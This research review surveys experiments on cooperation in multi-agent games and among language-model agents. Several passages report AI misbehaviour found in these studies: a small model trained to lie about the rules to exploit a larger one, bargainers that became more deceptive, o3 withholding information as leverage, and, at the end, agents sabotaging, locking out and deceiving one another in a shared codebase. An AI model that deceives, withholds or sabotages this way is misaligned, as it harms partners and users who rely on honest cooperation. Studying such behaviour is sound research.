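Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to find out which abilities the scores reflected. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it seemed to require, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated an ability θ for each of seven demands and a base rate ρ for when a demand is absent. The predicted score is the product of seven factors, one for each demand. Each factor is θ if the scenario has that demand and ρ if it doesn't. If ρ is 0.95, for example,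 an entry should score 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, in a scenario with none of the demands. If the scenario requires only reciprocity and the entry's ability for reciprocity is 0.5, the predicted score is about 0.37.

High-scoring entries had higher base rates, so they did well in scenarios that required none of the measured skills. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. This suggests the ranking partly measured general competence at the games. The estimates for individual skills are less certain, because some skills were needed in only a few scenarios and the model predicted some entries' scores poorly.

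### The Concordia contest

The next contest, in 2024, used text instead of pictures. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of situation. Merchants haggle over fruit, friends choose a pub, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate a defensive alliance, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Another language model acts as game master and decides the result of each action an agent attempts.

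All 25 teams had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Each team wrote the code around it, which controls what the model remembers and which questions it considers before acting. Using the same model made the comparison between designs fair, but the scores are weak evidence of how the much stronger models available in 2026 would perform.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score, to 1, the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so the participants may have fitted their designs to those scenarios.

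The first round tested each agent with background characters the organisers had designed. The best five agents then played one another and the baseline. The table gives their Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, a larger gap between two players' ratings means the higher-rated player is expected to win more often.

| Agent | First round | Against the other finalists |
|---|---|---|
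| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, led the first round but came last in the second, below the baseline. The winner, cgcal, looked for common ground between the other agents while taking its own expected profit into account.

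The ratings are only weak evidence that looking for common ground works better with capable strangers than trying to counter them. On the usual chess scale, MegaMind's 24-point lead over cgcal in the first round means it should win about 53% of the time, so the two were almost level. In the second round, cgcal led by 128 points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of the time. Smith and colleagues also ranked the finalists with three voting methods, and all three put cgcal first and MegaMind fourth. The results more strongly support the conclusion that agents with nearly equal scores against one set of partners can do very differently against another.

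Two teams designed agents to detect copies of themselves or possible colluders, but this time such agents came only 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first round.

### What an average over partners can hide

An agent's score in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can depend heavily on its partners. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds with each of ten partners. In test A, eight partners always cooperate and two always defect. In test B, eight play tit-for-tat and two always defect. The table gives average points per round.

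| Agent under test | Score in test A | Score in test B | Lowest score with any partner | What the eight cooperators earn in test A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Always defects | 3.40 | 1.02 | 1 | 0 |

The average scores hide two problems. The agent that always defects scores highest in test A by exploiting eight of its ten partners, and it comes last in test B. The unconditional cooperator scores a respectable 2.40 in both tests, although every defector exploits it as much as the game allows.

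Reporting each agent's worst result would show that the unconditional cooperator can be exploited, but it can't be the only measure, because an agent that always defects has the best worst result. A useful test would also report what each partner earned and how any agreement affected people outside the game. As a focal population, the two sellers from earlier would get an excellent score for keeping their prices high, even though their customers would pay more.

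Tests with unfamiliar partners measure generalisation, which training scores can't, but only to the kinds of partner the test includes. Melting Pot's background agents can respond to events within an episode, but they don't learn between episodes. An agent could therefore pass every scenario and still lose to a partner like M-FOS, which learns to exploit another learner by playing against it repeatedly. Adding more partners reduces this problem, but an adversary can always look for a policy that the test left out.

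### Changing how far interests overlap

An algorithm's ranking can also depend on how much the agents care about one another's results. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, studied this in 20 games in which each agent repeatedly decides how much of a budget to contribute. They kept the rules and payoffs of each game fixed and changed only the reward used for training:

- Private reward is the agent's own payoff.
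- Integrated reward adds the other agents' payoffs, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, plus a further term in some games.
- Cooperative reward is the average payoff of the group.

The weights represent how much one party depends on another. In a game based on Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD screens, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff, and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's. Sony's weight is higher because it relied more on Samsung's factories. As with reward sharing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a large enough weight can remove the dilemma.

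Pant and Yu compared independent learners with algorithms that use centralised training, in which agents can use information from the whole group during training but act on their own observations. In a game based on Apple's App Store, the best independent learner beat the best centralised algorithm by 8.1% under private reward, but trailed it by 1.7% under integrated reward and 3.5% under cooperative reward. The leading type of algorithm changed between private and integrated reward in 11 of the 20 games. In nine of those 11, as in the App Store game, independent learners led under private reward and centralised algorithms led under integrated reward.

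In a game based on the Apache software project, three related centralised algorithms broke down numerically in all 39 runs under integrated reward and all 39 under cooperative reward, but in only four of 39 under private reward. Pant and Yu don't know whether the failures came from the link between the agents' payoffs or from the larger or more variable rewards.

Anyone who claims that one algorithm is better than another in mixed-motive games therefore needs to say how far the players' interests overlap. Some of the differences in score are small enough to be due to chance, though. The scores also come from agents playing with their training partners, so a good result across all three rewards wouldn't show that an algorithm works well with partners it hasn't trained with.

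### Experiments with people

People are harder to anticipate than background agents, and what they know about each other can change how they play. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, groups of people succeeded in Clean Up when they could identify each other but failed when they were anonymous. Learning agents designed to seek a good reputation showed the same difference.

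In two other experiments, a trained agent managed the game instead of playing it. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, had people play for real money in networks of 16. Players chose whether to pay to benefit their neighbours, and the agent, a "social planner" trained in simulation, recommended which ties to make or break. By the end, 77.7% of choices were cooperative in the 13 groups with the planner, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups whose networks never changed.

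The planner moved defectors into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods rather than isolating them, which encouraged them to cooperate. The difference of 35 percentage points is large, but people in the same group influence each other, so the comparison rests on 24 groups rather than 384 independent people.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained an agent to divide a shared pool among players, who then decided how much to return with interest. They first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained the agent with these simulated players. With real participants, the agent produced a larger surplus than an unconditional welfare rule or a rule that rewarded players for what they returned. It was more generous when the pool was fuller, and it temporarily gave less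 to players who kept too much. The researchers then used the agent's behaviour to write a simpler rule that worked about as well and was more popular with players.

Both experiments are good evidence that a policy trained on simulated people can work with real ones. But the planner and the allocator had no payoffs of their own, and their designers trained them to help the group. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about an agent that plays for its owner, such as the extortionate programs that scored higher against people than generous ones did.

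In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either another person or a bot. They told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Playing longer with a cooperative bot didn't overcome participants' bias against bots. A test in which people think they are playing with another person may therefore overstate how well an agent will do once it has to disclose that it is a bot.

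## Language models trained in social dilemmas

Most of the agents described so far learned to play from scratch. A language model starts with habits learned from human text, and companies train it further to be helpful and polite, so it might cooperate from the outset. Researchers have tested whether a model keeps these habits when it is trained on its own reward in a social dilemma.

Some models already cooperate so little that training could hardly reduce it. In *CoopEval*, recent models consistently defected in dilemmas they played only once, whether or not they reasoned first. The training experiments mostly use repeated games, where a model has more reason to cooperate because its partner can respond to its earlier moves.

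### A game about coins and trust

In the central study, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4. The researchers called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models couldn't just rely on descriptions of it in their training data.

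In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. They simultaneously request a number of each item. If they request more of an item than there is, they share it in proportion to their requests.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Suppose Alice draws rock and Bob draws scissors, and neither can see the other's hand. Rock beats scissors, so each of the ten coins on offer is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 to Bob. Each player sends the other one message, which may be a lie, and then both request coins at the same time.

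If Alice asks for all ten coins and Bob asks for none, Alice gets 100 points and Bob gets 0. If both ask for all ten, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to Alice and 5 to Bob. Before the next round, both players see the hands and the requests, so they know who lied or was greedy.

Each player has the better hand half the time on average. Suppose a cooperative player asks for all the coins with the better hand and none with the worse one, while a greedy player always asks for all of them. Their average points per round are then:

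| Trust-and-Split | Cooperative | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| Greedy | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a very weak temptation to defect. Greed and fear are both 2.5, while mutual cooperation earns each player 22.5 more than mutual defection. If the game were repeated forever, grim trigger would sustain cooperation at any discount factor of at least 2.5/25 = 0.1, and Piche and colleagues used 0.96.

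### Training on a model's own reward

The researchers trained the models with a multi-agent version of GRPO, a common method for training language models. They ran several copies of each complete game with the same random draws, so the players got the same hands in each copy. They then compared what an agent earned from a given round onwards with its average in the other copies. If it earned 300 points from that round onwards in one copy and averaged 260 in the others, training made the text it wrote in that round of the higher-scoring copy more likely. Each model played against its own latest version, and training changed only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

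Models from all three families tested (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) ended up greedy in all three games. The loss of cooperation is clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where every model started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players before falling back, but Llama and Gemma models went directly from playing badly to playing greedily. It is therefore less clear that the Llama and Gemma models were cooperative to begin with.

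In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other their hands truthfully but still asked for all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner asked for all the coins whatever message it received. Honest communication is therefore weak evidence that two models are cooperating.

A known last round doesn't seem to explain the greed, because Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on fixed-length and random-length games. Cooperation was sustainable in theory, but the models didn't learn the retaliation needed to sustain it.

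Training on the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperation, but it left the models open to exploitation, as reward sharing does in the one-shot game. In Trust-and-Split, these models averaged 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum. With a greedy model, they averaged 17.5 to its 50.6. Even the simple cooperative rule in the matrix would have earned 25.

### Exploiting a larger model

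Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they kept fixed. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS, and the gap between their scores widened as training continued.

One of the small model's tactics was to misstate the rules. In one kind of exchange, the small model has scissors and GPT-OSS has rock, so the coins are worth more to GPT-OSS. The small model claims that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS uses its reasoning for arithmetic, does not consider that its partner might be lying, and accepts the claim.

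A single training run against GPT-5 nano, another fixed OpenAI model, gave a similar result. Each attack took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, and the GPT-5 nano attack cost about $300 in fees. Both target models used low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have exposed the lie. But the experiment shows that size alone doesn't protect a model from a much smaller one trained against it.

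The small model lied to GPT-OSS because GPT-OSS believed it, whereas two greedy models had no such reason to lie to each other. In bargaining, a model can also gain by misleading a partner that knows less. In *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), training Qwen3-8B bargainers to maximise their own gains made them more deceptive, although the reward had no term for deception and a penalty kept the models close to their original behaviour. Training both sides together led to a one-sided equilibrium that eliminated much of the joint benefit of trading.

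Larger models can learn to bargain hard too. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters gained more than twice as much from negotiations as far larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also did well against stronger partners that it hadn't faced in training. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes models better at getting what the reward measures. It is less informative about social dilemmas, because once a deal is worthwhile for both sides, any change in price that helps one side hurts the other.

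### Training for reciprocity

Piche and colleagues wanted cooperation without the weakness of shared rewards, so they used Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that encourages an agent to help its partner after the agent has done well and to hurt its partner after the agent has done badly. They also used older versions of the model as partners in half of the training games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen models trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round with each other, where mutual cooperation gives 3. Models trained without the method's extra term averaged 1.0. Against a partner that always defects, the models trained with the term lost only the first round and then defected too.

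The table gives average points per round in the other two games, with the first agent's score before its partner's. The cooperative and greedy agents followed fixed rules in Split No-Comm and were trained models in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
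| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Greedy partners gained only a few points more than the Advantage Alignment models. Less reassuringly, the models took advantage of partners that always cooperate (last row).

Some of this exploitation may come from failed training runs. Two of the eight runs in each of these games ended in greedy play, and the averages include them. If those two models treated cooperators the way ordinary greedy agents did, the other six averaged about 43 points with cooperators in Trust-and-Split, and the cooperators averaged about 44. In Split No-Comm, under the same assumption, the six averaged about 131 points and the cooperators about 114, so even the successful models probably exploited cooperators somewhat in that game.

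An alternative that needs no further training is to tell a model to play tit-for-tat. This produced roughly the right behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not robust cooperation in the other two games, even though the instructions explained what cooperating and defecting meant.

The most useful test for safety froze the Advantage Alignment models and trained a new model against them on its own reward. The same attack had worked on GPT-OSS, but here the new model learned to cooperate because greed led to retaliation. A company that deploys a fixed model needs this protection.

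Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they tested robustness by experiment and didn't prove a worst-case limit. A fixed policy is safe only if the best response to it is harmless, and reinforcement learning may fail to find that response. A different training method or a longer search might still find a lie that works.

The training was fragile. Models in Split No-Comm became greedy when trained without the older partners, and models in Trust-and-Split barely learned unless training compared games with the same random draws. If the extra term was too strong, models could increase its value by doing badly while their partner also did badly, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

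Pairing the model with older copies of itself wasn't enough, since every run without the extra term became greedy. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by varying an agent's partners, but those partners included randomly chosen fixed policies. Older copies of the same model may be too similar to one another to have this effect.

The method also failed on a second family of models, Olmo 3. In all three runs, which used the settings chosen for Qwen, the output became garbled after about 400 training steps. Different settings might have helped, but the positive results come only from Qwen 2.5. The method still needed the partner's rewards during training, and the language models played only in pairs.

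### Steering a partner that is still learning

A model that continues to learn from its partners faces a different kind of risk from a fixed model. Garcia Segura and colleagues studied this with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, in repeated matrix games where each move is a single letter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used in most of this report, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and each got 1 point per round.

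They then replaced one learner with a "shaper" trained using ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS to language models. As in M-FOS, the shaper trains on its total reward over several episodes (here five, of 20 rounds each), while its partner updates after each episode. The shaper's prompt includes a running count of past outcomes that carries over between episodes, so the shaper can track how its partner's behaviour is changing.

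The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner averaged 0.10. This is worse for the partner than the extortion described earlier, which leaves the victim more than 1 point and so limits the extortioner to about 3.67. The shaper's partner could have got at least 1 point per round by always defecting, but it had not learned to do so in training. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing.

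The shaper exploited models whether they initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The most cooperative model ended up with the lowest score, although the differences were tiny. An ordinary learner that received a count of outcomes within each episode still ended in mutual defection, so this extra information doesn't explain the shaper's advantage.

The same method helped both players when their interests were closer. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, and the average score was 1.30. When one player was a shaper, both learned to hunt the stag and averaged 3.96.

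Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that the shaper alone got 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3. The shaper then taught its partner to cooperate, and the partner averaged 2.86 points even though its own incentives hadn't changed. Shaping can therefore lead a selfish learner to cooperate, provided the shaper benefits from cooperation.

These results come from one very small model that could communicate only through its moves. A model that can negotiate might be better at steering its partner or at noticing when its partner is steering it.

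### Rewarding a norm

Designers can also reward cooperation directly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained the same Gemma model on the same Prisoner's Dilemma, but compared several rewards. One was the model's own points. Another, which they call utilitarian, was the sum of both players' points. A third, which they call deontological, was a penalty of 3 points whenever the model defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise.

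A model trained to maximize its own points learned to defect even against a partner playing tit-for-tat, which is a poor choice in a long game. The training probably credited each move mainly with its immediate payoff, so the result is weaker evidence about how selfish models that plan ahead would behave.

The utilitarian model cooperated whatever its partner had done, much like the models trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator, but in later tests it usually defected after its partner defected. This strategy is close to tit-for-tat. It requires remembering only the partner's last move, whereas Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards in training.

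The norm doesn't specify how to treat a defector, though. Cooperating with a defector and defecting against it both earn a reward of zero, so the training doesn't reward the model for protecting itself. The model's retaliation may come from habits it already had, and another model trained on the same norm might be easy to exploit.

Tennant and colleagues also rewarded models for their own points for 500 episodes, then switched to one of the moral rewards for another 500. In later tests, these models played much like those trained only on the moral reward. A selfish policy is therefore not necessarily permanent, at least in a model this small.

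The models may not have learned a principle. The utilitarian model also cooperated in a game where defecting gave the higher total, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the group's points. Its habits carried over when the researchers gave the two moves new labels, but swapping the meanings of the original labels changed how the models played, because training had partly tied their behaviour to particular words.

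*Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not with two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games suited the model's ability. Teaching reciprocity in pairs may therefore be a poor way to make a model behave well elsewhere.

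### Rewarding the group

Another option is to design the reward so that every model has an incentive to contribute. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Everyone Contributes!*, where several language models worked on a task one after another as a sequential public goods game. They proved that, under suitable settings, the game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. The trained groups beat single models on tasks that included mathematics and coding. Like reward sharing, this approach suits models with one owner, but it removes the dilemma instead of teaching models to handle one.

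Small differences in the reward can change which skills a model learns. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf, where some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them. Rewarding only wins gave erratic results. The average reward in Werewolf reached about 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38.

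More specific rewards worked better. A reward for identifying the hidden teams in Avalon, a similar game, raised one model's accuracy from about 55% to 78%. In a version of Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a player on the werewolf's side for drawing votes towards an innocent player. Its success rate rose by 2 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. This kind of training can therefore teach a model to detect deception or to deceive.

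It can also be hard to tell from a good group score which agents are cooperating. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained models with at most 4 billion parameters on a shared team reward. The models chose from a list of feasible actions, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, because they couldn't reliably steer an agent step by step. In Cleanup, an untrained model fired its cleaning beam on 96% of its moves, often facing the wrong way, and never collected an apple.

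Teams of seven agents collected about 93 apples per episode when they had the menu, a separate adapter for each agent, and training. In the run that Mao and Perrault examined closely, three agents specialised in cleaning, three in eating, and one hardly moved. When all seven agents shared one adapter, they collected almost no apples, because a single policy couldn't fill both roles.

In a cooking game where either of two agents could make soup alone, the team earned a high reward, but one agent did nearly all the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. When Mao and Perrault changed the kitchen so that neither agent could finish a soup alone, the agents learned to pass ingredients to each other.

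Training changed the agents' behavior in Harvest more than the score suggests. The team's total rose only from about 77 apples to 98, but untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents kept two or three alive until the end at step 400. About two agents harvested while the rest waited. Agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard limited the harvest by knocking each other out, but these agents held back without doing so. Restraint was also much easier for them because every apple counted equally for all of them. Mao and Perrault didn't train models on their own rewards for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether selfish models would have spared the patches.

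## Language model agents sharing tasks and resources

Researchers have also tested language models without first training them on a game. They give several copies of a finished model a role, some rules and a goal, and record how the copies interact. This is closer to how companies use models, but it makes failures harder to explain. In a fishing game, for example, a group may overfish because the game doesn't reward restraint, because the instructions encourage overfishing, or because the model can't predict when the fish will run out.

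### A lake where the agents can talk

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a set of three simulations in which five agents share a resource. The first is a fishing lake with the same numbers as the one described earlier, so each agent can safely take 10 tonnes a month. The other two apply the same arithmetic to shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners polluting a river. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and then talk. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it never recovers. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months.

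GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs (53%). Most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month, before the agents could talk. These models are now old, so the experiments on why groups failed are more useful than the scores, which are mainly of historical interest.

When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents from talking to each other, overuse rose by 22% for the four best models. Agents had mostly used their conversations to agree on limits. No model on its own chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time.

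Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock. Groups survived four months longer on average. The idea came from the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but the sentence also gave agents the result of a calculation they often got wrong, so the improvement may come as much from the arithmetic as from the moral reasoning.

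Models that better predicted what the other agents would do also kept the resource going longer, but survival correlated even more strongly with how well a model chose a sustainable catch by itself. Stronger models tend to do better on all such tests, so these correlations can't show that understanding others is the crucial skill.

A single selfish newcomer could disrupt even successful groups. Piatti and colleagues added one to groups of four GPT-4o agents after giving them three months to establish a norm. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent almost halved. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

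Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, tested such influence between different models. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained the fish stock in every run and caught almost the maximum sustainable amount, while groups of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut its catch after the others objected, and the stock survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in one run out of three. With three or four, it never survived, because the first catch left too few fish for any later agreement to help.

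The cooperative majority didn't always sustain the lake. Four GPT-4-turbo agents could do so on their own, but with one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, the lake lasted less than four months on average.

Talk may also be less useful when agents can break an agreement unseen. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six kinds of one-shot game. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then let it choose in private. On average, models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make, and some departures didn't harm the group. Agents in GovSim, by contrast, meet every month and can see who took too much, which gives them more reason to keep their word.

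### Does more reasoning help?

Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues found in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (2025) that models trained to reason did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found almost the opposite in a public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each agent could put up to 20 tokens into a pot per round. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or fine one another.

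Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, gave 18.7 tokens per round on average. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview gave only 5.4 and 9.2.

Both results make sense if reasoning helps a model work out what benefits it. A patient agent can gain from restraint in the lake game, but in this public goods game, if all seven agents share one pot, an agent gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it gives.

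But this explanation doesn't fit o3-mini, another reasoning model, which gave more at higher reasoning effort. It gave an average of 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At high effort, its agents earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had given anything. Their contributions alone should have raised their earnings to about 47.5, so fines must have destroyed roughly 10 tokens per agent per round.

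*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would limit their use of a shared resource when doing so was in their own long-term interest. Four copies of a model played households that generate electricity by day and use it at night. Each household was 2.75 kWh short per round, so together they needed 11 kWh from a shared reserve. The agents couldn't communicate. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its household's electricity supply running and a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

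The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. If it contained S kWh, it gained

rS(1 − S/60)

in the next round, before any wear from heavy use. This gain is greatest when the reserve is half full, and it falls to zero when the reserve is empty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed the refill rate r and left the agents' needs the same.

When the reserve could regain at least 11 kWh per round, groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 agents all preserved it. When it could regain at most 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 groups drained almost all of it within 24 rounds. Drawing 11 kWh every round would have emptied it in round 10. The groups took between 14 and 20 rounds on average, so they saved some energy, but not enough to preserve the reserve.

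The language models could have preserved the reserve by switching off some appliances. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish agents would do this with a discount factor of 0.95, but would drain the reserve at 0.90. The models' results were close to those calculated for discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92.

Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could have the same effect as impatience, so the models weren't necessarily impatient. There may also be more than one equilibrium, as in the fishing lake.

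More reasoning helped Gemini, but the other two models, GPT and Grok, showed no significant improvement. With low reasoning effort, Gemini's reserve averaged 46% below the level at which it refills fastest. With high effort, it averaged 10% below that level.

### When helping costs nothing

Agents may do badly in a social dilemma because they are tempted to defect. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that removed that temptation. Ten copies of a model worked for an imaginary company and had two tasks each at any time. Every task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at first. An agent could send a piece without penalty and still keep it. A directory listed which agents had which pieces, and all agents received a prompt to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue.

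The best policy is simply to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task once it is complete. A program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of o3 agents completed only 17% as many, while groups using o3-mini, a weaker model, completed 50% as many.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. In one version, software answered every request truthfully, so agents could fail only at asking for information and submitting tasks. In the other, software made all the requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them.

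They also tried remedies in the original version, including spelling out the best policy in the prompt and giving an agent a bonus, worth 10% of a task, for each piece of information it sent. The table shows the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

| Model | Original | Software answers | Software asks | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
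| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 | 31 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 | 63 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 95 | 19 | 77 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 75 | 70 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 14 | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 26 | 86 | 37 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 80 | 91 | 69 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 | 81 | 80 |

The evidence of unwillingness is strongest for o3. It did almost perfectly when software answered the requests and very badly when it had to answer them itself. The bonus nearly tripled its output. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first, and in one note it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote such notes. GPT-4.1-mini did badly even when software answered all its requests, so its main problem was a lack of ability.

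The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, although sending information was still free. Only 0.1% of its notes contained similar language, and it still answered about three quarters of the requests. But it submitted only 61% of the tasks it could have completed, compared with 95% in the original version. The large number of requests may have distracted it from its own work, so a low score in this version doesn't prove that a model is unwilling to help.

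The remedies don't match the diagnoses perfectly either. Yadav and colleagues classify GPT-5-mini as unwilling, but it improved more when they spelled out the policy than when they offered the bonus. As a third remedy, they hid the other agents' revenue, along with some messages and the agent's own earlier notes. This more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

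Groups of more recent models can also fail when all the agents want the same result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four Claude agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

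Here agents paid too little attention to information that only one of them had, but agents can also be too trusting. In another experiment, an agent had to choose a route using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical might help with the lying scout, but it might also make groups even less likely to listen to one member with crucial information.

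Agents also had difficulty sharing a project. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often proposed conflicting code changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a lot of shared work with a high rate of accepted changes. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference, and all the games were bad.

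Agents did better when they didn't depend on one another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, including many in code that a set of independent agents had not searched. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two groups found about as many flaws for the same amount of computation.

### Three agents and one codebase

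In its experiment on incompatible goals, Anthropic instructed three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program on the same server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

The agents' interests conflicted because only one version could replace the original. But endless fighting could make the program unusable, which would be bad for all of them. With every model, the agents soon interpreted the others' changes as deliberate interference. They sabotaged one another's work, tried to lock one another out, and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

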